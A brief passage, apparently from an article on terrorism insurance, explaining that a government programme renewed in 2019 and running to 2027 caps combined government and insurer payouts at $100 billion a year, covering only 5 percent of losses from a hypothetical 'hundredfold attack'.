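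The programme, which Congress last renewed in 2019 and which runs until the end of 2027, also caps what the government and insurers together pay for insured losses at $100 billion a year. Even if every victim of the hundredfold attack had bought insurance, the capped amount would cover 5 percent of their losses.
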